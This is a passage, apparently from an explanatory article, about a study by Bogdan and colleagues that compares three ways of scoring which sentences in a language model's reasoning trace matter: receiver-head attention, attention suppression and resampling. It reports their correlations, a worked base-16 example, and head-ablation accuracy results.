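The third method uses only attention weights. Some heads concentrate their attention on a few earlier sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues call these receiver heads. To find them, they computed for each head how much attention each sentence receives from sentences at least four positions later, and selected the heads in which this distribution has the most extreme peaks. The 16 most extreme heads mostly attended to the same sentences, with a mean correlation of 0.60, compared with 0.45 for randomly chosen heads.

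#### The measured correlations

These are the mean Spearman correlations with the resampling scores over the 20 traces:

| Score compared with resampling | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Attention from receiver heads | 0.22 | 0.17 to 0.30 |
| Attention suppression, all pairs of sentences | 0.20 | 0.12 to 0.27 |
| Attention suppression, pairs fewer than five sentences apart | 0.34 | 0.27 to 0.40 |

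The correlation between suppression and resampling was positive in 19 of the 20 traces, so the two measures are related. Bogdan and colleagues call these correlations substantial, given that the methods measure partly different things, but they are low in absolute terms. At a correlation of 0.20, two methods put only about 57% of pairs in the same order.

Resampling and suppression are both ablations, yet they agree no better with each other than receiver-head attention agrees with resampling. This is partly because resampling includes indirect effects. For example, a sentence may propose a check that produces a new number, which the final answer then uses. Resampling measures an effect of the proposal on the answer, because without the proposal the number might never have appeared. Under suppression the number is still in the text, so the model can finish without attending to the proposal.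 The correlation is higher for nearby sentences, which fits this explanation because fewer steps can come between them.

Noise must account for another part. When an event happens half the time, the difference between two groups of 100 runs has a standard error of 0.07, about as large as the smallest effects the paper discusses, which are around 0.06. The error is larger when few runs pass the filter for a different meaning, and the paper warns that scores become unreliable with fewer than ten runs.

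#### A change of output reverses the ranking

In the same traces, the choice of output affects which sentences appear most important. Earlier work had often measured a sentence's importance by interrupting the model and forcing it to answer at once. Bogdan and colleagues did this 100 times before and after each sentence. Calculations had the largest effect on these forced answers, but under resampling, sentences that state a plan or express doubt had more effect than calculations.

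Both rankings make sense, because a model that has to answer immediately benefits from a finished calculation, while one that can keep writing will usually produce that calculation once it has a plan. In one trace, the model first generates the wrong answer, 20, for the number of binary digits in the base-16 number 66666. Sentence 13 then contains the plan to convert the number to decimal, which leads to the correct answer, 19. Resampling shows a sharp rise in accuracy at that sentence, but forced answering does not.

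Receiver heads also attended more to sentences expressing planning or doubt than to calculations. The researchers acknowledge that the attention a sentence receives depends partly on its position in the trace, so this agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

They also tested whether receiver heads matter by switching them off and, for comparison, switching off an equal number of other heads from the same layers. On 32 problems, the intact model was right 64.1% of the time.

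| Heads switched off, out of 1,920 | Accuracy without receiver heads | Accuracy without other heads |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48.8% | 52.7% |
| 512 | 27.7% | 37.3% |

With 512 heads turned off, the difference is statistically significant (p = 0.02), but that is more than a quarter of the model's heads. With 256 turned off, the confidence intervals overlap almost completely. The heads whose attention best picks out important sentences thus seem only somewhat more necessary than the rest.
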